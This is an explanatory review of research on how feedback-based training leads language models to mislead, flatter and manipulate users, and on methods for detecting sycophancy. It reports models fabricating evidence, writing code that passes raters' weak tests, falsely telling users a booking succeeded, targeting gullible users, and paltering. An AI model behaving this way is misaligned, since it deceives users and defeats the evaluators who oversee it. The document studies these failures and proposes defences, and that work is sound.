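### More approval, but no more correct answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, the model chooses between two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for its choice. The key comes from three to five people who read the passage without a time limit. In the programming task, the model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of its tests (34 on average).

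They trained the reading model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers to questions of this kind, and the other from general Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. In a pilot study, their raters had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the set. This rule's correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters, which was 0.63.

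The researchers then sampled 250 questions from each dataset and asked people to judge the answers. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

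| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were mistaken | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape behaviour, reports that correctness barely changed (−1.8) with the general reward model. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong more often than chance.

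Between 71% and 90% of the raters, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. The raters didn't try less hard either. Those on the reading task used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and those on the programming task took slightly longer over the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on the answer key. Correctness rose, and these models misled raters far less than those trained on the imperfect rewards. The fault was therefore probably in the rewards rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

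### How the wrong answers persuaded

Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. It would start by defending one choice and end by defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After RLHF, it defended the same choice throughout. It still invented evidence, but this now included statistics and quotations that seemed to settle the question. It also selected real sentences from the passage that appeared to support the wrong choice, and its causal errors became harder to spot.

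The programs changed in a similar way. Incorrect programs now often passed every test a rater wrote but failed many in the full set. They had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the code was harder for raters to follow and they relied on their tests instead. The programs also had fewer of the errors that raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. On one problem, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, while the later model's passed 26.8%. Raters easily found the mistake in the earlier program, but the later one passed every test its raters wrote, and they judged it correct.

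Wen and colleagues call this behaviour *unintended sophistry* because nobody had instructed the models to mislead. They also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on their own.

### The reward model that never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who wrote *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), had planned to build on this work. When they read the code for the reading task, they found that the reward model received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories.

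The policy was missing information too, because the code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models process), although the passages average about 5,000. When Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, it judged that about 86 to 88% no longer contained enough to answer the questions. When they reran the original training, the policy settled on a single letter and gave it about 98% of the time, so it was not working out its answers from the story.

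They then repaired the experiment for the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the reward model and the policy, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and changed the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it chose. With these changes, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had stayed at about 50%.

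This is a serious challenge to the reading results, but it covers only one of the three set-ups, and no human raters judged the repaired model's answers. The repair also changed several things at once. To separate them, Chandna and colleagues took the full stories away again but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the pattern they had set out to explain, rising reward with falling accuracy, did not return. They attribute that pattern entirely to the missing information, but their own test doesn't support this, and the older model or its prompts must have contributed.

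Their definition of the problem is also narrow, because it leaves out models whose accuracy stays at chance while their reward rises. Such models may still be learning to persuade, and Wen and colleagues reported something close to this. Only a study with human raters could show whether they are.

Such a study could also find that the repaired model's remaining errors are very convincing. The model could still mislead people less often than it did before training, because it makes fewer errors. Suppose raters accepted 70% of its wrong answers, the rate Wen and colleagues found after RLHF with this reward. Only 28% of its answers are wrong, so raters would accept a wrong answer on about 20% of questions. Before training, the model was wrong roughly 51% of the time and raters accepted roughly 47% of its errors, so it misled them on about 24% of questions.

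The programming result has held up better, though Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that experiment. The experiment's code also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and capped the programs' length, which may have encouraged dense programs that raters struggled to read. But the reward came from running the programs, so it partly reflected whether they were correct. The result is limited as evidence about RLHF because the reward was a fixed rule modelled on raters' habits, not learned from their choices.

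### Was the missing evidence a bug?

Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion in their reply to Chandna and colleagues. They said they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to simulate raters who don't have time to check a long article. They added that shortened texts are common in popular training software, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They still consider the behaviour unintended because they never asked for deception or rewarded a model for deceiving people, though they accept that where to draw that line is debatable.

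The reply is partly convincing. A 5,000-token passage is nearly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so a rater with three minutes can read about a fifth of it. But that rater can still search the passage for a quotation and discover that the model made it up, which the reward model could never do. The wish to imitate hurried raters also doesn't explain why the policy saw so little of the story. The reading experiment therefore tested a judge with no access to the evidence, which is a more extreme case than a judge with too little time.

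Chandna and colleagues don't deny that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they think flaws in this experiment's set-up inflated the effects, and they doubt that it shows how strongly the incentive affects models trained with standard RLHF and paid raters.

### What a judge can reward without the evidence

The dispute is most useful for what it reveals about the judge. Write $q$ for the question with its two choices, $s$ for the story and $y$ for the policy's answer and argument. Whether the answer is right depends on all three, but the reward model computed only

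$$r(q, y).$$

Two versions of a story can differ in one detail that makes choice A right in the first and choice B right in the second. An argument for B gets the same reward in both cases. The reward can favour the truth only as far as the question hints at the right answer. Otherwise it depends only on how plausible the argument sounds, so the policy learns to produce plausible arguments.

Suppose a model's answers start out right half the time and convincing half the time, with no connection between the two. A judge without the story gives 0.5 extra reward for a convincing argument and nothing for a correct answer. In the exact solution used in earlier sections, training at an optimisation strength of 4 makes 88% of the answers convincing and leaves 50% of them right. A judge with the story would still give 0.5 for a convincing argument but add 1 for a correct answer, so the same training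 would make 98% of the answers right and 88% convincing.

The calculation assumes that the policy can identify the right answer. If the policy hasn't seen the relevant part of the story, even a perfect judge can teach it little more than which answers are generally likely.

This agrees with Lang and colleagues' theory of raters who see only part of what happened, and it also applies to flattery. A rater who knows no medicine might judge the two replies about amoxicillin more accurately if given a reliable page on antibiotics than if told to value the truth.

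### Indifference to the truth

A policy can also have the evidence and learn to disregard it, if the judge doesn't have it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, studied this with a measure based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with what it appears to believe:

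$$\mathrm{BI} = 1 - |\mathrm{corr}(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gives a statement when answering a multiple-choice question about it, and $y$ is 1 if the model tells the user the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user the statement is false. A model whose claims follow its beliefs scores near 0, even if those beliefs are mistaken. A model that consistently lies also scores near 0, because its claims are reliably the opposite of its beliefs. A score near 1 means the claims are almost unrelated to the beliefs.

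In the main experiment, a shopping assistant could see a table of product features that the customer couldn't. The customer asked for a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and the researchers controlled whether the table listed it as present, listed it as absent or left it unspecified. They tested Llama 3 8B before and after training it on customer satisfaction.

| What the table showed | Assistant said the product had it, before training | After training |
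|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If the three cases were equally common, the table would list the feature 73% of the time when the original assistant said "yes". After training, that figure would drop to 39%, barely better than the 33% a customer could have assumed without asking. The Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, so the correlation between belief and claim fell from about 0.62 to 0.34. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew, rather than confused about the products.

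Training also made *paltering* more common, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. The harm associated with paltering, measured by how good the customers' purchases were, nearly doubled and ended up greater than the harm from unsupported claims. A judge who checks only whether each sentence is true would miss paltering. Another language model labelled these behaviours and matched the majority of human labellers 70 to 90% of the time, but the human labellers agreed with one another only slightly.

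The paper describes the training as RLHF, but no human supplied the feedback. The models came from an earlier paper by much the same team, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and chose between two assistants immediately after talking to them. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model learns from a judge who can't see the table and hasn't yet received the product, but not that human customers would have given the same ratings.

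The earlier paper offers some evidence that real people react similarly. In a study with 200 participants, people gave the model trained on immediate satisfaction an average of 3.74 out of 5. After buyers learned whether their product met the requirements, the average fell to 2.65. The researchers had trained another model on ratings that the simulated customer gave only after seeing what happened next. People gave that model 3.69 at first and 3.71 afterwards, and 23% regretted their purchase, compared with 64% for the first model. As in the reading task, training favoured the truth when the judge had the relevant facts.

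A much larger experiment found a related trade-off in politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 participants. Training and prompting methods that made the models more persuasive also made their factual claims less accurate. Some of the models were trained specifically to persuade, so the study can't show that ordinary approval ratings have this effect. It does suggest that accuracy can suffer when developers select for persuasion, even with real audiences.

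### Users and paid raters are different judges

Many companies also collect feedback from users, which is free and plentiful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model could learn from it. They started with a version of Llama 3 8B that had already been through safety training, and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings:

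- When users wanted support for a harmful habit, the model learned to encourage it.
- When users asked for help with a booking and the booking system failed, the model learned to tell them that it had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, the model learned to play down the consequences.
- When users asked political questions, the model learned to agree even with extreme views.

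The first and last cases are plainly flattery. The booking case is closer to the experiments above, because the user rewards good news but can't see the error.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour in their ratings. Williams and colleagues then made the first setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognise these users from the information it had about them and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

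Suppose harmful encouragement earns a reward of 1 from 2% of users and −1 from everyone else. A model that can't tell users apart would average −0.96 by encouraging them all, so training discourages it. If the model can identify the 2% from the conversation, it can encourage only them and earn 1 each time. The other users never see the behaviour, so their sound ratings don't protect the 2%.

Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because the policy usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on raters in general, such as the polished arguments in the reading task. The main exception is raters who talk to the model themselves, since their messages can reveal something about them. An outside rater would also immediately recognise many of the harmful replies in the first setting, even if the user was grateful for them.

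Unlike paid raters, users eventually find out whether the flight was booked or the television has an 8K screen. But a thumbs-up given during the conversation comes too early to reflect what they learn.

Williams and colleagues added a second judge, a language model that removed harmful conversations from the training data, but this helped only partly. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from lying about success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the second judge was less likely to catch. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data.

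The experiment used only simulated users, some of whom behaved quite unrealistically. The researchers reply that a small minority of real users who reward harmful answers would be enough to cause the problem. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how many such users there are, or whether a company's other safeguards would outweigh their ratings. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 suggests that user ratings can do damage in practice.

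In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a Meta test with real users, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart emoji. They argued that expert raters who follow written guidelines may not share ordinary users' priorities. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, often in conversations about companionship or at a friendly goodbye. The researchers combined this reward with existing ones for helpfulness and safety, and tried it at two strengths.

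In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower strength and 28% at the higher one. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, though helpfulness fell only slightly at the lower strength. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone, and under stronger optimisation the model began ending replies with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to them.

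These are real signs that a model can learn to seek its users' approval, but a bubbly tone is not strictly flattery. None of the three rewards directly measured factual accuracy, so if the model had also become more willing to agree with mistaken users, the extra hearts would still have counted as an improvement.

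## Detecting flattery without an answer key

The extra heart reactions to Meta's chatbot would have looked like progress even if the chatbot had started agreeing with mistaken users. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, passed the company's checks but flattered users after its release. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

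### How a flattering update passed its checks

OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. The company said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new model complimented users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

Besides the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the update added fresher data and made better use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from a few days earlier, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not measure how much each change contributed in either post.

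Before the release, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by in-house experts | Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Dedicated test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

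The company weighed a vague impression against good numbers and relied on the numbers. By Sunday 27 April it could see the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

The automated tests were unlikely to catch the problem, because a model can solve every coding exercise and still praise a hopeless business plan. The user trial was more misleading, since a flattering model is likely to do well in it. Only the experts sensed that something was wrong, and they worried more about the model's tone and style than about its tendency to agree with users.

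OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early. The posts don't describe the new tests, but Sharma and colleagues had already published four suitable ones in 2023.

### Why satisfied users are poor detectors

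OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. This should help where users eventually discover the truth, such as when a television turns out not to have an 8K screen. But someone who asks whether she treated her sister badly may never find out that the answer was wrong, and she may keep coming back because she liked the answer.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how often models side with users and how this affects people. They collected replies from 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, to three kinds of prompt, including advice questions and harmful statements. For these two kinds, another language model judged whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

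- On 3,027 requests for advice, the models' endorsement rate was 48 percentage points above that of people, who endorsed the user in 39% of cases.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.
- On 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a signature, the average endorsement rate was 47%.

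The paper gives a figure of "48%" and a headline figure of "49% more often", which is easy to misread. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats the 49% but, below a chart, gives gaps of 38 to 55 percentage points. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same study, contains the raw counts. On the advice questions, the models endorsed users about 87% of the time on average, more than twice the 39% rate for people.

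Those rates exclude replies that took no explicit position, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's advice and 68% of the human advice. Across all replies, the models endorsed the user in about 25% and objected in about 3%, whereas people endorsed in 12% and objected in 19%. The models differ from people mostly in how rarely they object. The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be.

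The comparison needs no answer key, but it treats the crowd's verdict as the standard. On the Reddit posts, the human endorsement rate is 0% because the researchers chose posts where the crowd had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The comparison is most useful where the crowd is a reasonable authority, as it may be on whether to leave rubbish in a park, and least useful where the crowd shares the user's mistake.

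The paper's three experiments, with 2,405 American participants, tested how such endorsement affects people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be wrong in one of four conflicts, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

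| Average difference, flattering minus critical reply | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

In an exploratory analysis of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Neither a warm tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either rating in the table.

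Participants nonetheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. In the two experiments for which the paper gives percentages, they trusted the flattering AI 6 to 9% more and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also had trouble recognising the flattery. In the live chats, 7% of those who talked to the flattering bot spontaneously called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical bot. A company that chose between these bots by satisfaction, trust or return visits would pick the flattering one.

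However, the experiments compare two extremes. In the live chats, the researchers told one bot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, whatever the user had done. They included no neutral bot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. So we can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from condemnation. The flattering bot was at least realistic, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users at similar rates when given the same conversations.

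The live chats also don't show that people prefer agreement when they are wrong. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party, where either side might have a case. Some participants were probably in the right and had good reason to dislike a bot that condemned them. The imagined conflicts are better evidence because a crowd had already judged those conflicts.

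### Stating the opposite view

If users can't recognise flattery in a single reply, we can use the *reversal test*, which compares replies to users who believe opposite things. In *How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend*, Plutarch recommended a similar test for human flatterers, which was to pretend to change your tastes and see whether your companion changed with you.

Suppose a tester sends a model two versions of the question about the cold, one in which the user believes antibiotics will shorten it and one in which she believes they won't. The tester repeats each version many times and counts how often the model endorses the claim that antibiotics help.

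| Model | Endorses the claim to a believer | Endorses the claim to a doubter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
| Flattering | 70% | 5% | 65 points |
| Wrong but steady | 98% | 98% | 0 points |

The gap shows even a tester who knows no medicine that the flattering model's answer depends on the user's opinion. It can also show that some answers must be false. If the model tells the other 95% of doubters that they are right, it is misleading either 70% of the believers or 95% of the doubters, because the two groups can't both be right. The tester can conclude this without knowing which group is being misled.

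A related test compares a model's answers when the user states an opinion with its answers when the user states none. Yao and colleagues ran this test on their checkpoints. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* adds wrong beliefs to questions to separate the errors that a user's opinion causes from those caused by ignorance. Suppose a model gets 20 questions in 100 wrong either way and another 15 wrong only when the user suggests the error. Subtracting the 20 from the total of 35 leaves the 15 errors that the user's opinion caused. This version of the test needs an answer key, both to choose the wrong beliefs and to count the errors.

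Questions about a quarrel or a career have no such key. Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, adapted the idea to them by giving nine open models the same situation in eight versions. One was neutral. In others the user sounded confident or hesitant, asked for reassurance, mentioned that others agreed, expressed distress, or framed the matter from the opposite side. The last version asked the model to judge independently. Each reply $y$ gets a score $\mathrm{Syc}(y)$ of 1 if it sides with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and the sensitivity for one situation is the average difference over all 28 pairs of versions:

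$$\mathrm{SPSS} = \frac{1}{28}\sum_{a<b}\left|\mathrm{Syc}(y_a)-\mathrm{Syc}(y_b)\right|$$

If the model sides with the user in $m$ of the eight versions, this comes to $m(8-m)/28$. One changed verdict gives 0.25, and an even split gives the maximum of 0.57. The result is zero if the model sides with the user in all eight versions or in none. On open requests for advice in the experiment, the models tended to affirm the user under most of the wordings, so their low sensitivity reflected constant approval rather than independence. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the rate of affirmation under the neutral wording.

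Random answers cause the opposite problem. A model that chose each verdict at random would average 0.5, close to the maximum, even though the user's wishes had no effect on its answers. A tester therefore has to check whether answers move in the direction the user wants to separate flattery from noise. Huang and colleagues found that answers often moved that way. Requests for reassurance and signs of distress tended to increase affirmation, while the opposite framing and the instruction to judge independently tended to reduce it.

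### When the user's opinion is evidence

A reversal test can also misclassify good reasoning as flattery. In the earlier example, a doctor tells the model that her patient has developed a bacterial sinus infection. The description alone made the infection 30% likely, and her opinion raised that to 79%. If she had said there was no infection, the same arithmetic would have lowered it to about 5%. A perfectly rational model would therefore change its estimate by 74 percentage points when the tester reversed her opinion, and a naive test would count that change as flattery.

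Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to separate the two by asking a model for probabilities rather than verdicts. They used three tasks: predicting how a conversation would end, judging whether an act was moral, and judging whether it was acceptable in a given culture. For each case they asked for the probability of an outcome $X$ before some piece of evidence $E$ (the prior), and for the probability of seeing that evidence if $X$ were true and if it were false (the likelihoods). Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the model should assign to $X$ once it has the evidence, if its own estimates are to fit together:

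$$P^*(X \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid X)\,P(X)}{P(E \mid X)\,P(X) + P(E \mid \neg X)\,(1-P(X))}$$

Atwell and colleagues also asked the model directly for the probability of $X$ given the evidence, with no opinion stated, with the opinion of a third party who had a common first name, and with the user's opinion ("I believe"). Any stated opinion might be evidence, but if the model knows nothing special about either person, the user's opinion should count for about as much as the third party's. They treat any extra shift towards the user's opinion as sycophancy.

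Suppose the question is whether a buyer and a seller will agree on a price. The model gives a 40% prior. The seller then lowers the price, which the model considers 60% likely if they are heading for a deal and 20% likely if they aren't. Bayes' rule gives $0.24/(0.24+0.12)$, or about 67%. When asked directly, the model answers:

| Opinion in the prompt | Model's estimate | Log-odds | Distance from 67% |
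|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | 3 points |
| Maria believes they will agree | 75% | 1.10 | 8 points |
| I believe they will agree | 85% | 1.73 | 18 points |

Maria's opinion moves the estimate by 0.25 in log-odds, and the user's moves it by another 0.64. That additional shift measures sycophancy. The last column gives a second measure, the distance between the model's estimate and its own Bayesian answer. The two measures can point in different directions. For example, a model that underreacted to the lower price might estimate 50% without anyone's opinion and 65% with the user's. The shift would be sycophantic, but it would happen to bring the estimate closer to the Bayesian answer of 67%.

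In the experiments, all six models in the main comparison moved significantly further for the user than for the third party.

| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

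An extra shift of 1.16 would move an estimate from 50% to 76%, while a shift of 0.07 would move it only to 52%. A test without the third party would have overstated GPT-4o mini's flattery, because most of its movement was a response to an opinion regardless of whose it was. The comparison doesn't show whether that response was reasonable.

The effect on consistency depended on how a model had treated the evidence before it was given the user's opinion. Where Llama 3.2 3B had overreacted to the evidence, adding the opinion increased its typical error by 0.21 on the probability scale. Where it had underreacted, the error fell by 0.09. The error rose by only 0.04 over all cases, so an average can hide most of flattery's effect on a model's estimates.

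These errors are changes from estimates that were already poor. With no opinion in the prompt, the models were typically 20 to 45 percentage points away from their own Bayesian answers. The Bayesian answer also ignores everyone's opinions, so a model that sensibly learned from an informed opinion would still appear to have made an error. Comparing the user with the third party is therefore the better measure of flattery.

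This test has a weakness too, because the user may know more than Maria. A woman who says she believes her sister is still angry has met the sister, and Maria presumably hasn't, so it would be rational for the model to shift further towards the woman's view than towards Maria's. A tester can reduce this problem by making the two people equally well informed, for example by attributing the same diagnosis first to another doctor and then to the doctor who is asking. The test also covers only the probabilities a model states when someone asks for a number, and a model could give a sober estimate but still write the same user an encouraging letter.

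Atwell and colleagues also used their measure to train the smallest Llama by fine-tuning it on its own most consistent answers. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66, so the model had largely stopped favouring the user and started deferring to anyone. When the researchers sampled each estimate five times, the total shift towards a stated opinion was larger after training than before. A variant that rewarded the more consistent of two answers reduced the total shift under both ways of asking.

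### Asking outsiders to recognise flattery

Much flattery has no probability attached, and some of it is a matter of manner. Rehani and colleagues designed their Social Sycophancy Scale for such cases, to be filled in by outside readers. It started with 30 statements, which 291 people used to rate chatbots in conversations about stress. The researchers cut the list to 16 and had another 291 people rate new conversations, in which some chatbots were told to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. After this round, eight statements remained, in three groups. The researchers then checked whether the same groups appeared when 295 more people rated a fresh set of conversations. They largely did, although one of the usual measures of fit was slightly outside its accepted range.

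Each statement gets a rating from 1 to 5. The results from the second sample show how differently the three groups behave:

| Group | Example | Flattering bot | Challenging bot | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | Supported the user's viewpoint | 4.46 | 2.70 | −0.01 |
| Obsequiousness | Showed excessive flattery | 3.82 | 2.17 | −0.26 |
| Excitement | Seemed excited to engage | 3.93 | 3.51 | +0.24 |

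The more excitement people saw in a chatbot, the more they trusted it, the more highly they rated its information, and the more they wanted to use it. Chatbots that seemed more obsequious got lower ratings on all three. Uncritical agreement, the group closest to endorsing a false claim, was not related to any of them. The results were nearly the same in the third sample. These are correlations, so they don't show that adding excitement to a chatbot would make people trust it more. But they suggest that a developer who removed obsequious compliments and kept the uncritical agreement would lose little in user ratings and might even improve them.

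This also helps explain why trial users liked the GPT-4o update but the public soon found it fawning. People notice exaggerated praise more easily than they notice agreement. A future model that exaggerated its praise less could agree with mistaken users just as often and draw fewer complaints.

Rehani and colleagues tested the scale only on readers, and they note that flattery may be harder to spot for the person receiving it. The participants who discussed their own conflicts with a flattering bot called it objective about as often as others did, which supports that suspicion, so outsiders should do the rating. But the scale has only been used to compare bots with opposite instructions, which is much easier than detecting a modest change between two versions of the same assistant.

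Paying outsiders to read thousands of conversations is expensive, so the researchers also had three language models apply the scale to all 838 conversations in their collection. Each model separated the flattering bots from the challenging ones even more clearly than people had. However, human readers rated the two kinds of bot only about 0.4 points apart on excitement, while the models rated them 1.9 to 2.2 points apart. The models may have classified a bot as sycophantic overall and then raised all its scores to match. If so, they can sort extreme cases but can't reliably identify the kind of flattery.

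### A falsehood told to everyone

Imagine again a chatbot from 1975 that tells every user that stress causes stomach ulcers. A reversal test would detect no flattery, because the chatbot gives the same answer to a user who blames stress and a user who suspects an infection. Its probabilities could also be consistent. If it starts out 95% sure about stress and considers a new symptom equally likely under either explanation, Bayes' rule leaves it at 95%, and it can keep that estimate no matter who disagrees. Outside readers would see it contradict the user who suspects an infection and rate it low on uncritical agreement, although it should have told her that she might be right.

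The tests correctly show that the chatbot isn't flattering its users. But if developers train models to pass them, a stubborn model will do as well as a truthful one, and so will a model that tells everybody the matter is complicated.

To tell these models apart, someone has to decide whether a correction was due. In the Meta study of preference data, a language model made that decision. A grader that shared the belief about stress would label the infection theory invalid and count it as a failure whenever a model rightly took that theory seriously. Adding graders that had learned from the same medical textbooks wouldn't help, just as more ratings from the same raters can't reveal a mistake they all make.

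| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings and trials | Failures that annoy people | Flattery that people enjoy |
| Hands-on expert testing | Odd behaviour for which nobody has written a test | Small changes, and anything the testers also find agreeable |
| Comparison with human advice | Models that approve far more often than people do | Cases where the crowd is wrong |
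| Reversal test | Endorsement that follows the user's opinion | Constant approval, steady falsehoods, and whether the opinion was good evidence |
| Bayesian test with a third party | Deference to the user beyond what another person's opinion receives | Deference to everyone, coherent false beliefs, and flattery that doesn't affect a stated probability |
| Social Sycophancy Scale | Agreement and fawning that outsiders notice | Whether the agreement was warranted |
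| Grader that labels claims valid or invalid | Failure to correct errors that the grader recognises | Errors that the grader shares |

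## What can stand in for an independent judge

Researchers have proposed many substitutes for an independent judge, which we can compare by how much information they add to training that doesn't come from someone's approval. Some add a great deal, while others only reorganize the existing approval data or require the independent judgments they are meant to replace.

### Tasks that a program can check

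Proof checkers, programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules, come closest to an independent judge. A wrong proof gets no reward, however well it reads and however much the user hoped it was right. Tests of computer programs work similarly, but a faulty program can pass them more easily because they try only some of the possible inputs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests, it learned to write programs that human raters accepted but that failed many of the other tests.

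Shapira and colleagues point out that a biased reward means something different when it comes from a checker. A reward model trained on ratings may favour agreement because it accurately reproduces what the raters preferred, but if a checker favours a wrong answer, somebody specified it badly and can fix it.

Events can also show whether a forecast was good. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a model thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, its expected score is $0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$. If it states 100% to please a user who is hoping for the event, its expected score is 0.30. The model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, so this reward discourages flattery. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking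 by What It Is Not*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme for AI safety, used the Brier score as a training reward. This improved forecasts more than fine-tuning on examples or putting examples in the prompt did.

Most of what people ask an assistant can't be checked independently. Many factual questions, such as whether antibiotics cure colds, do have an answer key, but people write the keys and can make mistakes. A key from 1975 would have listed stress as the cause of stomach ulcers. Training on it would have taught the error more consistently than any group of raters, because the key would have marked the same wrong answer correct every time.

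### Ratings that wait for the outcome

A user who rates advice on the spot is partly predicting how things will turn out, and the advice shapes her prediction. Liang and colleagues, whose shopping assistant learned to claim features that products didn't have, tried to separate the rating from the prediction. In their method, a simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. Another model, the *world model*, then simulates what happens next, such as the customer finding out whether the television has an 8K screen. The customer rates the conversation only after that.

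The world model can make its prediction without access to what the assistant told the customer. The assistant therefore gains nothing by raising her hopes, even if the world model is sometimes wrong, because its errors don't depend on the assistant's claims.

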